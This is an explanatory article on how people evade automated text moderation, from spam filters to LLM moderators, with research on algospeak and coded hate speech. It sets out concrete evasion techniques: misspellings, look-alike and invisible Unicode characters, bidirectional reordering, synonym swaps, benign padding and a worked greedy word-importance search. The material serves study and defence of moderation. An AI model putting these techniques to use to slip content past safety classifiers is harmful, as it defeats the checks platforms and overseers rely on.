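# Altered text and automated moderation: how people evade text classifiers, and what is at stake for censorship and privacy

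## What is a text classifier, and what counts as an attack on one?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score, such as "toxic" or "spam", to a piece of text. Social media companies, email providers and some governments run classifiers over what people write because there is too much for human readers to check. A classifier, or a large language model doing the same job, is an automated moderator when it decides whether a post is published, removed or sent to a person for review. People who know or suspect that such a program is screening their writing often change their wording or spelling to get past it. Researchers call text adversarial when someone has changed it so that a classifier mislabels it while human readers still get the meaning.

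Suppose a forum for vegetarian cooks bans offers of meat, and a member posts "Selling smoked h4m, message me". Anyone on the forum can tell what is for sale, but a program that searches each post for the word "ham" finds no match and lets the post through. Obfuscation means changing how a word is written to hide it from a machine, as the member did here. Evasion means getting a text past a classifier that would have flagged the original wording.

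### From post to decision

The simplest filter is a word list, and it makes mistakes even when no one is trying to evade it. If the forum blocks the letters h-a-m wherever they occur, it also blocks "shampoo" and "Birmingham". If it blocks only the whole word, "h a m" gets through. If it deletes spaces first to catch that, it blocks "light the stove with a match", because "withamatch" contains "ham". The operator can add "h4m" to the list, but the member will then think of another spelling.

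Most large services therefore add classifiers that learn from examples people have already labelled. A classifier first splits a text into units called tokens, a step known as tokenisation. One simple method cuts at every character that is not a letter, which turns "h4m" into "h" and "m" and loses the word that mattered. Even if the tokeniser keeps "h4m" whole, the classifier may have learned nothing about it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They kept only tokens and other features that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000. A newly invented spelling would have had no weight in either filter.

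Current language models mostly use subword tokenisation, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common character sequences. A familiar word is usually one token, while an odd spelling breaks into several. The model can often work out the word from those fragments and their context, which a word list cannot do. But the tokens leave out much of how a text looks on the screen. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that automated moderators work mainly on tokenised text and may capture only part of what spacing, emphasis and layout convey to a human reader.

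Next comes the score. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a naive Bayes filter, long the standard type for spam, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the score if it is more common in spam, or lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. In an invented example for the vegetarian forum, the first term is −1.0 and the weights are 0.8 for "selling", 0.9 for "smoked", 2.5 for "ham" and 0.3 for "message". The post scores 3.5 with its normal spelling. Replacing "ham" with "h4m", which has no weight, lowers the score to 1.0. If the threshold is 2, and only scores above it count as violations, the classifier does not flag the altered post.

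Most modern classifiers still produce a number that somebody has to turn into a decision, although they do not offer a simple list of word weights. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated comments for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Coral's comment software for news sites used that score with a default threshold of 0.8, which each newsroom could change. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag along with a score from 0 to 1 for each category, but developers should not read those scores as probabilities, according to the documentation in a forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

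Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses separate systems for prediction and decision. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers, whose rulings are used to train the model. Reviewers get posts whose sentiment is unclear or whose language or imagery depends heavily on context, and the order in which they review posts depends partly on severity (Meta, 2024). Humans may do less of this work in future. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which more advanced models take over once they have consistently beaten the existing systems in tests. People will still handle the hardest cases, including final appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

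### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a permitted text that the classifier flags. A false negative is a forbidden text that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. If the forum lowers its threshold from 2 to 0.8, the program catches "Selling smoked h4m, message me", which scores 1.0. It also catches "Selling smoked paprika, message me", which scores the same if "paprika" has no weight, so no threshold can separate the two posts. Successful obfuscation gives a forbidden text a score similar to those of permitted texts, and an operator who tries to catch it by lowering the threshold alone will flag permitted texts too.

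Reducing the number of legitimate messages a spam filter blocks can let through many more spams. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) ran a naive Bayes filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics discussion list. When they set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at ten times the penalty for missing a spam, the filter missed 94 spams and blocked two legitimate messages. At a thousand times the penalty, it missed 165 spams and blocked one legitimate message. Letting in 71 more spams to spare one legitimate message may still be worthwhile if that message is important, such as a job offer.

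Meta made a similar tradeoff on a far larger scale in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, a tradeoff he said would catch "less bad stuff". By the end of March, the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The higher thresholds alone may not explain either change. Meta had also switched off some of its worst-performing systems and improved others, and it attributed the rise in violent content partly to users sharing more of it.

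Error figures also need a stated denominator. Lowd and Meek's false positive rate is the share of *legitimate messages* that the filter blocks. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) instead gives the share of *enforcement actions* that were correct, which averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 9,000 bad posts and 9,900 good ones, so more than half of its removals are mistakes even though its false positive rate is only 1%.

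### A definition of adversarial text

Let f be the classifier together with its threshold, so that f(x) is either "flagged" or "allowed" for any text x. The attacker starts from a text x for which f(x) = flagged, and looks for another text x′ that meets two conditions:

1. readers take the same meaning from x′ as from x;
2. f(x′) = allowed.

"Smoked h4m" meets both conditions, but "smoked goods" meets only the second, because readers can no longer tell what is being offered. If a post offers ham in plain spelling and the classifier misses it, that is an ordinary false negative, not an attack.

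Condition 2 is easy to check but condition 1 is not, so researchers may measure only condition 2. Yang and colleagues criticize earlier studies for judging success by the classifier's output without checking whether people could still understand the text. A reported attack success rate, the share of altered texts that evade the classifier under the conditions of the test, may therefore include texts that people can't understand.

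"The same meaning" is also a matter of degree, and it depends on who is reading. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, build this into their version of the problem. They write d for the amount of alteration, U(d) for the share of a given audience that still understands the text, and D(d) for the probability that the classifier flags it. The attacker then picks the d that maximises

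U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

An alteration can be scored by multiplying the share of readers who understand the text by the share of the time it escapes the classifier. With made-up figures, a light change that 95% of readers understand and the classifier flags 60% of the time scores 0.38. A heavier change that 70% understand and the classifier flags 20% of the time scores 0.56. A private code that is never detected but that only 5% of readers understand scores 0.05, and is useless to anyone who wants an audience.

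In a small trial of this idea, Fillies and colleagues altered twenty false statements about COVID-19 in seven different ways and used the language model GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. Replacing words with code words worked best, and an average of 2.7 code words per sentence was enough for the model to miss half of the statements. But when asked to restore the original words, the same model succeeded only 40% of the time after a single substitution. Many of those evasions may therefore not be successful attacks by the definition above, because the meaning was lost before the classifier failed. The evidence is thin, since a language model stood in for the human audience and restoring exact words is harder than getting the gist. Still, it shows how much a success rate can overstate an attack's effectiveness when nobody checks condition 1.

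### From spam to "good words"

Spammers were altering text to evade filters long before social media companies had the problem. Once filters had learned which words were typical of spam, senders began breaking those words up with stray punctuation and padding their messages with innocent ones. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this as a formal game. The spammer replaces a message x with A(x), but only if the benefit of getting through outweighs the drawbacks of the changes, such as a less effective advertisement. In their simulation, the spammer knew the filter completely and could add up to twenty words per message, and all 481 spams got through. Lowd and Meek then asked how a spammer without such knowledge would find "good words", the words typical of legitimate mail. Adding random words from a dictionary backfired, because so many spammers had already tried it that a random word made a message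 look more like spam.

### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends greatly on the attacker's access to the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which changes will move its output most. Anyone who downloads an open-source moderation model has this access to it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the results. Ordinary platform users have only this second kind of access, and they may not even see a score. A score helps a lot because, unlike a bare "allowed" or "flagged", it shows whether a change brought the text closer to being allowed even when the text remains over the threshold.

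The query budget is the number of times an attacker may test a text against the classifier. Lowd and Meek measured how much queries help a spammer get past a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. The table gives the number of good words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

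| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word counts, no queries | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Test words until enough of them work | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Test further and keep the strongest words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat for a spammer who could run tests. Lowd and Meek attribute this weakness to its larger weights. It gave many words strongly negative weights, so each such word that a spammer found and added lowered the score a lot. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it will handle text written to evade it. The exact figures come from 2004 filters and are weak evidence about today's models.

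Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek think that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get ten million spam emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. Someone posting on a social network can run far fewer tests, since each one is a post that can count against the account. For this reason, more recent work often assumes that the attacker can make only a few queries. Yang and colleagues allow their attack three per text.

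### Why the change need not be invisible

Adversarial examples became famous through pictures. Researchers found that they could alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that nobody could tell the difference, yet an image classifier would give it a different label. Much of the later work on defences kept this setup, in which the attacker is given a random image and may change it only within a small numerical limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling one.

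Text is hard to change imperceptibly, because a pixel can become one percent brighter but no letter is one percent of the way from "a" to "b". Leaving aside lookalike and invisible characters, a careful reader can spot even the smallest edit, though in moderation this usually does not matter. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish *indistinguishable* changes from *content-preserving* ones, and illustrate the latter with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or put a thick border around it to defeat the copyright detector. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want to see the fight, so in effect they collude with the attacker. The buyer of smoked h4m likewise notices the odd spelling and doesn't mind. Fillies and colleagues describe this with terms from linguistics, in which the human readers are the message's addressees and the moderation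 system is a bystander. Unlike most secret codes, the message only has to get past a machine and can remain readable to other people.

Some readers, such as the target of a disguised insult, don't want the message and can report it to a human moderator, who can easily read "h4m" as "ham". But the target still has to understand the insult for it to hurt, so the sender, like the ham seller, can only alter the text as much as the reader can undo. People who share a background or have talked together for a long time can follow much heavier changes than strangers can. This is how whole communities come to use algospeak, the coded words and spellings that users adopt to avoid moderation they know of or believe in.

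## Who alters posts to get past filters, and why?

People alter posts for reasons that range from teaching sex education to recruiting for the far right, and the reason is rarely clear from the altered spelling. Some fear they will lose viewers or income if they use the plain word. Others belong to a community that a platform is trying to restrict, have something to sell, or want to spread hatred without losing their accounts.

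### Instagram's banned hashtags

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags popular among pro-eating-disorder users, who treat anorexia and bulimia as acceptable ways of living. Users could still post these hashtags, which included "thighgap", "thinspiration" and "secretsociety". Instagram left other tags searchable but added a warning about graphic content, with links to help.

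*#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how the community responded to Instagram's tag bans. Users mostly replaced the banned tags with respellings like the one in the study's title. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), the 17 moderated tags had hundreds of variants, about 40 each on average, and "thighgap" alone had 107. Posts under the new spellings drew 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts under the originals, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community did.

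Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed the extra engagement to search. Before the ban, searching for a tag brought up only that tag, but afterwards the same search brought up dozens of similar ones that Instagram had not blocked. She may be right, but the figures also fit another explanation. The most committed members were probably the ones who learned the new spellings, and they may already have been posting darker material and liking each other's posts more before the ban. In that case, the ban did more to separate these members from the rest than to change their behaviour. Either way, it did not break up the community. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable, linking to help organisations on the results page and offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

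*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who stopped adding a letter to blocked tags and instead avoided hashtags and other telltale words altogether. This made their posts harder for strangers to find, but it also left almost no text that a classifier could use to detect them.

### Creators who fear losing viewers

TikTok's users depend on a recommendation program to show their videos to strangers, so they worry about losing reach as well as having videos removed. Many believe in "shadowbanning", in which a platform leaves a post up but shows it to few people or none, without telling the poster.

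Nineteen TikTok creators explained in interviews in June and July 2022 why they used algospeak. They had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and most lived in the United States. Their subjects included sex education, lesbian and gay life, pole dancing, comedy and books, and by their own account their videos generally broke no rules. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote "harassment" on a video, and TikTok removed it for harassment. The video stayed up once the creator partly disguised the word. Another creator named a sex toy aloud and lost the video's entire soundtrack. Others wrote "fake body" across videos of people in revealing clothes, hoping the software would not classify the skin as real.

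These creators had not been given a list of forbidden words, so they worked one out by trial and error, by reading the community guidelines and by copying other creators. Many also thought the program was learning their codes. When they thought swapping a letter for a digit had stopped working, they moved to invented words such as "seggs" for "sex", and then to emojis, hand gestures and whispering. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) likewise found that TikTok users combine altered text, speech and images, and it treats the whole repertoire as the beginnings of a distinct style of online language.

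The interviews are good evidence of people's motives but poor evidence of how often plain words cause trouble. The interviewers found people by searching TikTok for algospeak, wrote to 198 of them and interviewed 19, so people who had always used the plain words without trouble were unlikely to be included. Even so, one of the 19 had been talking openly about abortion rights and was surprised to see others disguising the word "abortion".

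A few of the creators were selling something. They scrambled the phrase "link in bio", which directs viewers to a web address on the creator's profile, because they thought TikTok discouraged it. Fraudsters and spammers also have a commercial motive, though what they sell may be worthless or illegal.

### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured how common the practice is in Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot over captioned clips. Recaps contain a lot of text and violence, so they probably contain more algospeak than, say, videos about pets. Zhao collected 200,913 recaps from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of these channels also operated under the same name on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers.

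The creators typically said the sensitive word aloud and altered it only in the caption. They often replaced a Chinese character with Latin letters that stand for its pronunciation. For example, 精灵 (*jingling*, "elf") becomes 精L, which a Chinese reader can easily fill in. Zhao used software to read the captions off the screen, then used a version of the language model GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of algospeak to pick out altered terms and guess the originals. Zhao checked every entry by hand and ended up with a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary leaves out emojis, split or missing words, and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so counts based on it are minimums.

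Altered terms appeared on about 80% of the channels but in only 15% of the videos. The next table shows how many times creators altered words for some of Zhao's topics, and what share of all uses of those words they altered.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
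| Sex | 1,586 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.2% |

The counts for all the topics add up to roughly 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, so creators altered even the words they sometimes disguise only 2.7% of the time. Much of the altering happened on a minority of channels, and 30% of channels had altered shares above 10%.

China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants for making them. Platforms then wrote the ban into their own rules. Some narrators altered the word "first" even when they were not advertising anything, such as when saying that the detective was the first to arrive. The dictionary contains hardly any politically sensitive names, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects altogether.

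Zhao found no measurable relation between a Douyin channel's followers or likes and how much the channel altered its text. Videos in which the narrator read out a paid advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than other videos, after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. Neither result supports Zhao's expectation that creators with more money at stake would alter more words.

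But the pattern differed by topic. Zhao compared the videos containing advertisements with others the same channels posted on the same day. Creators altered words such as "most" and "first" more often in the videos with advertisements (3.0% against 2.2%) and words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%). Perhaps they took more care over a rule that actually applies to advertising and less over rules they had only heard about. Zhao can't explain why they relaxed on the other topics, and only 498 videos had such advertisements, so I would not rely much on this comparison.

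### Real filters and rumoured ones

Zhao concludes that what users believe about moderation matters more than what platforms moderate. Part of the evidence comes from Cizhua and Check51, two commercial programs that creators use to check for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran both programs on it. Together, the programs flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 35.7%. They also flagged words that creators had left alone about 4,000 times.

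Creators and the companies that advise them evidently disagree about what is forbidden. But neither program is Douyin's filter, and as Zhao points out, a company that sells warnings has a reason to give too many. The programs may also miss words that Douyin restricts. The 35.7% figure therefore measures agreement between two sets of guesses, and does not show that the other 64% of alterations were unnecessary.

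A Douyin vice-president, Liang Li, has said some of the supposed bans do not exist. Chinese users often write 米 (*mi*, "rice") when they mean money, and Liang called such terms "just rumors being spread around" by unofficial guides to the platform. Liang said the restrictions apply to e-commerce, not to ordinary users. Liang is in a position to know, but a platform has an interest in denying that it hides posts. Douyin also says it can moderate sensitive words even when users alter them. If both statements are true, ordinary users gain nothing by writing "rice", because the plain word is allowed, and if it were banned, Douyin could moderate the substitute too.

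Some word filters are certainly real. Instagram hid the eating-disorder tags. In 2022 a TikTok search for "kermit sewer slide", which sounds like "commit suicide", brought up a helpline instead of videos, so TikTok's search filter already covered some algospeak. Both examples concern search, and it is much harder for a creator to find out whether using a plain word makes a platform recommend a video to fewer people.

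Suppose a creator says "suicide" in one video and gets 400 views, then says "unalive" in the next and gets 4,000. The new word may have helped, or the second video may have been better or luckier. The creator will probably keep saying "unalive" and will never learn how the second video would have done with "suicide", so the habit can last for years even if no filter targets that word.

An audit could separate the two explanations. Researchers would upload pairs of videos, identical except for one word, from similar accounts and compare how many people the platform showed each video to. They would need many pairs because views vary so much from one video to the next. Neither Zhao's study nor the TikTok interviews included such a test, so we can't tell from them what share of algospeak is a response to real filtering. Zhao does show that creators go further than the published rules require,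 as with the narrators who disguise "first" in stories that advertise nothing.

An altered word on a platform doesn't prove that the platform filters it, because creators who upload the same video everywhere have reason to write for the strictest site. The makers of the recaps on YouTube had probably written their captions with Douyin in mind. Zhao did not know whether YouTube restricted any of the words, but viewers outside China were still reading the disguised versions.

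### Does algospeak protect speech?

The case for algospeak is that it lets people say things they would otherwise have to leave out. The creator who made the video about sexual assault kept it online by disguising one word. Zhao similarly contrasts self-censorship, in which people stay silent, with algospeak, in which they get the message across. For someone whose harmless videos keep disappearing, a silly spelling may be a minor inconvenience.

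In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the technology writer Dash (2026) argues that the harm is much greater. Dash describes people discussing a rape case at Cornell University who wrote "grape" or used a picture of grapes, apparently without thinking about it. Dash has also heard people say "he unalived himself" in conversation, where no filter applied. The linguist Adam Aleksic, interviewed in Scientific American about his book *Algospeak*, studies the same spread of "unalive" from online to offline speech. Dash worries that a generation is growing up with a vocabulary determined by platforms, or by guesses about what platforms want, and no longer notices.

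Dash objects to words that people choose to appease a platform, but not to content warnings, abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, or lighter words used because the subject is painful. Dash also points out that some readers use their own filters to avoid posts about rape or suicide, and these stop working when everyone writes "grape" and "unalive", whether or not the platform is really filtering anything. A reader can block "grape" too, but will then miss posts about fruit, and the Instagram tags show how quickly new variants can appear.

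In *Say what?*, an opinion piece in a Canadian student newspaper, Grierson (2026) adds that algospeak causes misunderstandings and trivialises serious subjects, and that the restrictions people use it to avoid may not exist. "Seggs" does sound childish in a discussion of sexual health, but neither Grierson nor Dash offers evidence that readers take a suicide less seriously when the writer says "unalive". A euphemism might also help some people raise a subject they would otherwise avoid.

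Dash advises people to say what they mean, though he concedes that this may take courage and even some sacrifice. A sex educator who lives off TikTok views could lose a month's income by using the word "rape", while a writer with a personal website risks very little. Yet every creator who avoids the plain word makes it look a little more dangerous to the next one. Zhao describes how such a norm can sustain itself once most people follow it, even if the platform enforces nothing. Clearer rules from platforms would help only if creators believed them, and Douyin's denials have not persuaded the people who still write "rice" instead of "money".

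### Coded hatred

In February 2026 a local politician from the AfD, a German far-right party, shared an Instagram video about elites who drink children's blood. The story is a medieval slander against Jews. The caption attributed the idea to "an Austrian painter", meaning Adolf Hitler, and asked if he had been right. It also paired the word "elite" with an emoji of a juice box, since "juice" sounds like "Jews" in English. Few of these words would be worth banning on their own, because a filter that blocked "Austrian painter" would also block posts about Gustav Klimt. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) uses the video to introduce a study of antisemitism on TikTok, where users often express hatred through numbers, emojis or jokes.

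The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, has collected similar material. Its *Coded Hate* shows a video that combines the hashtag "austrianpainter" with "Never Lose Your Smile", a cheerful slogan that would mean nothing to an outsider on its own.

UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes research on two forums that were popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and that Reddit had removed. Writers who only imply antisemitism can avoid social stigma as well as censorship, because they can deny having meant it. People would therefore have a reason to use these codes even on a platform with no moderation.

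The codes also mark who belongs. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted by hand the comments on a single TikTok video, a *Daily Mail* clip of Elon Musk's speech and disputed gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The clip had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Among the ordinary praise for Musk, they found emojis, numbers and symbols that referred to neo-Nazi ideas, and food emojis that stood for Hispanic and Black people. Some commenters explained to newcomers how to use the codes correctly, which amounted to a public invitation to join. The researchers chose the video because it was popular and contentious, so their findings do not show how common such comments are on TikTok in general.

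A sex educator who writes "seggs" wants every viewer to understand it. An extremist may want one group of readers to understand a post and everyone else to see nothing wrong with it. Fillies and colleagues' formula for weighing readability against detection can cover both cases, but the extremist's audience is only the in-group, so a code that baffles 95% of the public may still succeed.

Some codes do reach the wider public. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) traces antisemitic slang from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to mainstream platforms. As the slang spreads, it keeps its original meaning for insiders, but that meaning becomes easier to deny because more people encounter the slang without knowing where it came from. Benzoni, who works at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, argues that banning a list of words will not solve this, since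 new ones appear faster than blocklists can catch them. If moderators ban a term after people unaware of its origin have begun to repeat it, they will remove those people's posts along with the extremists'.

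## How does a small change to a text flip a classifier's decision?

Changing one letter or swapping in one synonym is sometimes enough to flip a classifier's decision. Researchers found this by comparing a classifier's score before and after each change, whereas people who write "seggs" or "unalive" are guessing at what a filter will catch. A classifier works on numbers that represent pieces of text, and a change that hardly matters to a reader can replace those numbers with very different ones.

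### Misspellings and missing spaces

Suppose a member of the vegetarian forum offers "smoked sausgae". A classifier that works on whole words looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word outside it with the same "unknown" word, so the phrase becomes "smoked" followed by "unknown". In the training examples, "unknown" stood for rare names, foreign terms and typing errors, mostly in innocent posts. It is therefore weak evidence of meat, and the score falls.

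Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found an odd result of this rule when they reproduced seven hate-speech classifiers. One seemed far better than the others at leaving alone posts that were offensive but not hateful, because its vocabulary lacked more than 40% of the words in an average post and its training had linked unknown words with the harmless category.

A language model with subword tokenisation might instead receive "sausgae" as "sa", "us", "ga" and "e" (an invented split). All four pieces were common in its training data but rarely appeared together, so the model had little chance to learn to associate the sequence with sausages. Other words in the post, such as "smoked", may still indicate the topic.

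Gröndahl and colleagues also wrote programs that altered hateful posts, and measured how well classifiers could still detect them. To create typing errors, they swapped two letters near the middle of a word, because readers depend more on the first and last letters. The table shows the results for two of the seven classifiers. One uses whole words, and the other uses runs of one to five characters, so it can still detect "saus" when "sausage" is misspelled as "sausgae". The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

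| Alteration | Character-based classifier | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Two letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Extra spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Common words added at the end | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The two classifiers were trained on different collections of posts, so the drop within each column is more informative than the difference between columns. Removing the spaces turned each post into one long unknown word, and the word-based classifier then caught almost nothing. The character-based classifier was less affected because most of the short letter sequences it uses remained intact.

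### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store text as numbers, using Unicode, a standard that covers most of the world's writing systems. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers. If the forum member writes "ham" with the Cyrillic letter, readers still see "ham", but the classifier receives a word that was probably absent from its training data. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that such swaps, including ones between characters that looked less alike, substantially reduced the performance of language systems on several tasks, while human readers had little or no trouble with them.

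Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied look-alikes along with three other changes that readers can't see:

- Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen. Between two words, such a character adds an unknown item to what the classifier receives. Inside a word, it can also break the word into shorter pieces.
- Unicode has control characters for mixing left-to-right scripts such as English with right-to-left ones such as Arabic. A writer can use them to store letters in a scrambled order that the screen puts right. The classifier receives the scrambled order.
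- A text can contain a letter followed by a backspace character. The screen shows neither, but the classifier processes both. This is harder to use in practice, because most programs drop deleted text when someone copies and pastes it.

Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers tested them on language models. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company found in 2018 that attackers were putting them inside malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters. The paper identifies 24 characters suitable for this purpose.

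Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The systems translated text, picked out names, compared sentences, or judged sentiment or toxicity. For each text, a search program looked for the places where up to five invisible changes would do the most damage. It started with 32 random candidates, then varied and recombined them for up to ten rounds, keeping the most damaging versions. It used only the system's output, but could query the system any number of times.

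All eight systems were vulnerable. A single change noticeably reduced performance, and three changes broke most of the models. On 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia, look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on that classifier, probably because its tokeniser ignores them, and they also failed against the systems for recognising names and sentiment. So whether a change works depends on a detail of the software that an outsider can discover only by testing.

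The changes also have to reach the reader intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested look-alike and invisible characters sent between phones over ordinary text messaging and its successor, RCS. The characters arrived unchanged and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. A filter can undo many of these changes by cleaning up unusual characters first. Without that step, it processes a different text from the one on the screen.

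### Synonyms and paraphrases

Spelling checks and character clean-up do nothing against a change of wording. If the seller writes "gammon" instead of "ham", the classifier receives a correctly spelled word that may well have been in its training data. The score falls only if "gammon" was rarer in the forbidden examples, or if it usually appeared alongside more innocent words in the training data. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar effects on a language model, so most synonyms change the score very little, and an attacker has to look for the exceptions.

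*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example from a classifier that detects propaganda. With 94.76% certainty, the classifier labelled as propaganda a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to call the Trump administration firm on Russia. An attack program tried 26 rewordings. The last replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence as free of propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. The loaded word "hysteria" was still there. The change alters the logic a little by turning a concession into a reason, but hardly anyone would say that it removes the propaganda.

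A paraphrase changes many words at once, and often their order. This gives the classifier more unfamiliar material, but it is also more likely to lose the meaning. In the same tests, a program that paraphrased entire texts reversed the decision on 82% of news articles. But its versions scored only 0.09 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the originals, so they would have been useless to anyone who wanted to spread the articles.

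### Harmless padding

A writer can also keep the forbidden words and add innocent ones, as spammers did with "good words". The invented filter for the vegetarian forum gave "Selling smoked ham, message me" a score of 3.5, above its threshold of 2. If "lentils", "recipe" and "thanks" each have a weight of −0.6, adding all three lowers the score to 1.7, and the post passes with its offer unchanged.

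Gröndahl and colleagues point out that weighing all the words in a comment against each other is a poor way to judge abuse, because a comment that contains an insult is insulting even if the rest of it is friendly. A classifier that works this way lets friendly words offset the insult. In their tests, which added between 10 and 50 words to each post, looking at characters instead of words gave no clear protection, because the original text was still intact and the added words gave the classifier more evidence that the post was harmless.

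### A search for the words that matter

The number of possible combinations of replacements grows too fast with the length of a text for an attacker to try them all. If each word can be left alone or replaced with any of ten others, a five-word sentence has 11⁵ = 161,051 versions. Most black-box attacks that replace words therefore use a greedy search, which makes the most promising change first and doesn't revisit it.

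The search begins by finding out which words the score depends on. If s(x) is the score of the full text, the importance of word i is

importance(i) = s(x) − s(x without word i).

Suppose the forum now has a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.50. It gives the sentence "Selling delicious smoked ham today" a score of 0.91 (all scores in this example are invented). The attacker then deletes each word in turn.

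| Deleted word | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| ham | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| smoked | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| selling | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| today | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| delicious | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The attacker can't leave out "ham", because then nobody would know what was for sale, so they list possible replacements, such as "pork", "gammon" and "cheese". "Cheese" fits the sentence and would probably get a very low score, but it fails the check on meaning, so the attacker rejects it without testing it. "Pork" scores 0.88 and "gammon" 0.62. The attacker keeps "gammon", but its score is still over the threshold, so they move on to the second word in the ranking, "smoked". Replacing it with "cured" lowers the score to 0.57, and replacing it with "smoky" lowers it to 0.44. That is below the threshold, so the search stops with "Selling delicious smoky gammon today".

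This search took ten queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and four for the replacements. It can miss a solution that needs two changes at once, neither of which helps alone. It also needs the classifier's score. If the forum showed only "flagged" or "allowed", four of the five deletions would return "flagged", and the attacker could not compare the effects of deleting "smoked" and "delicious".

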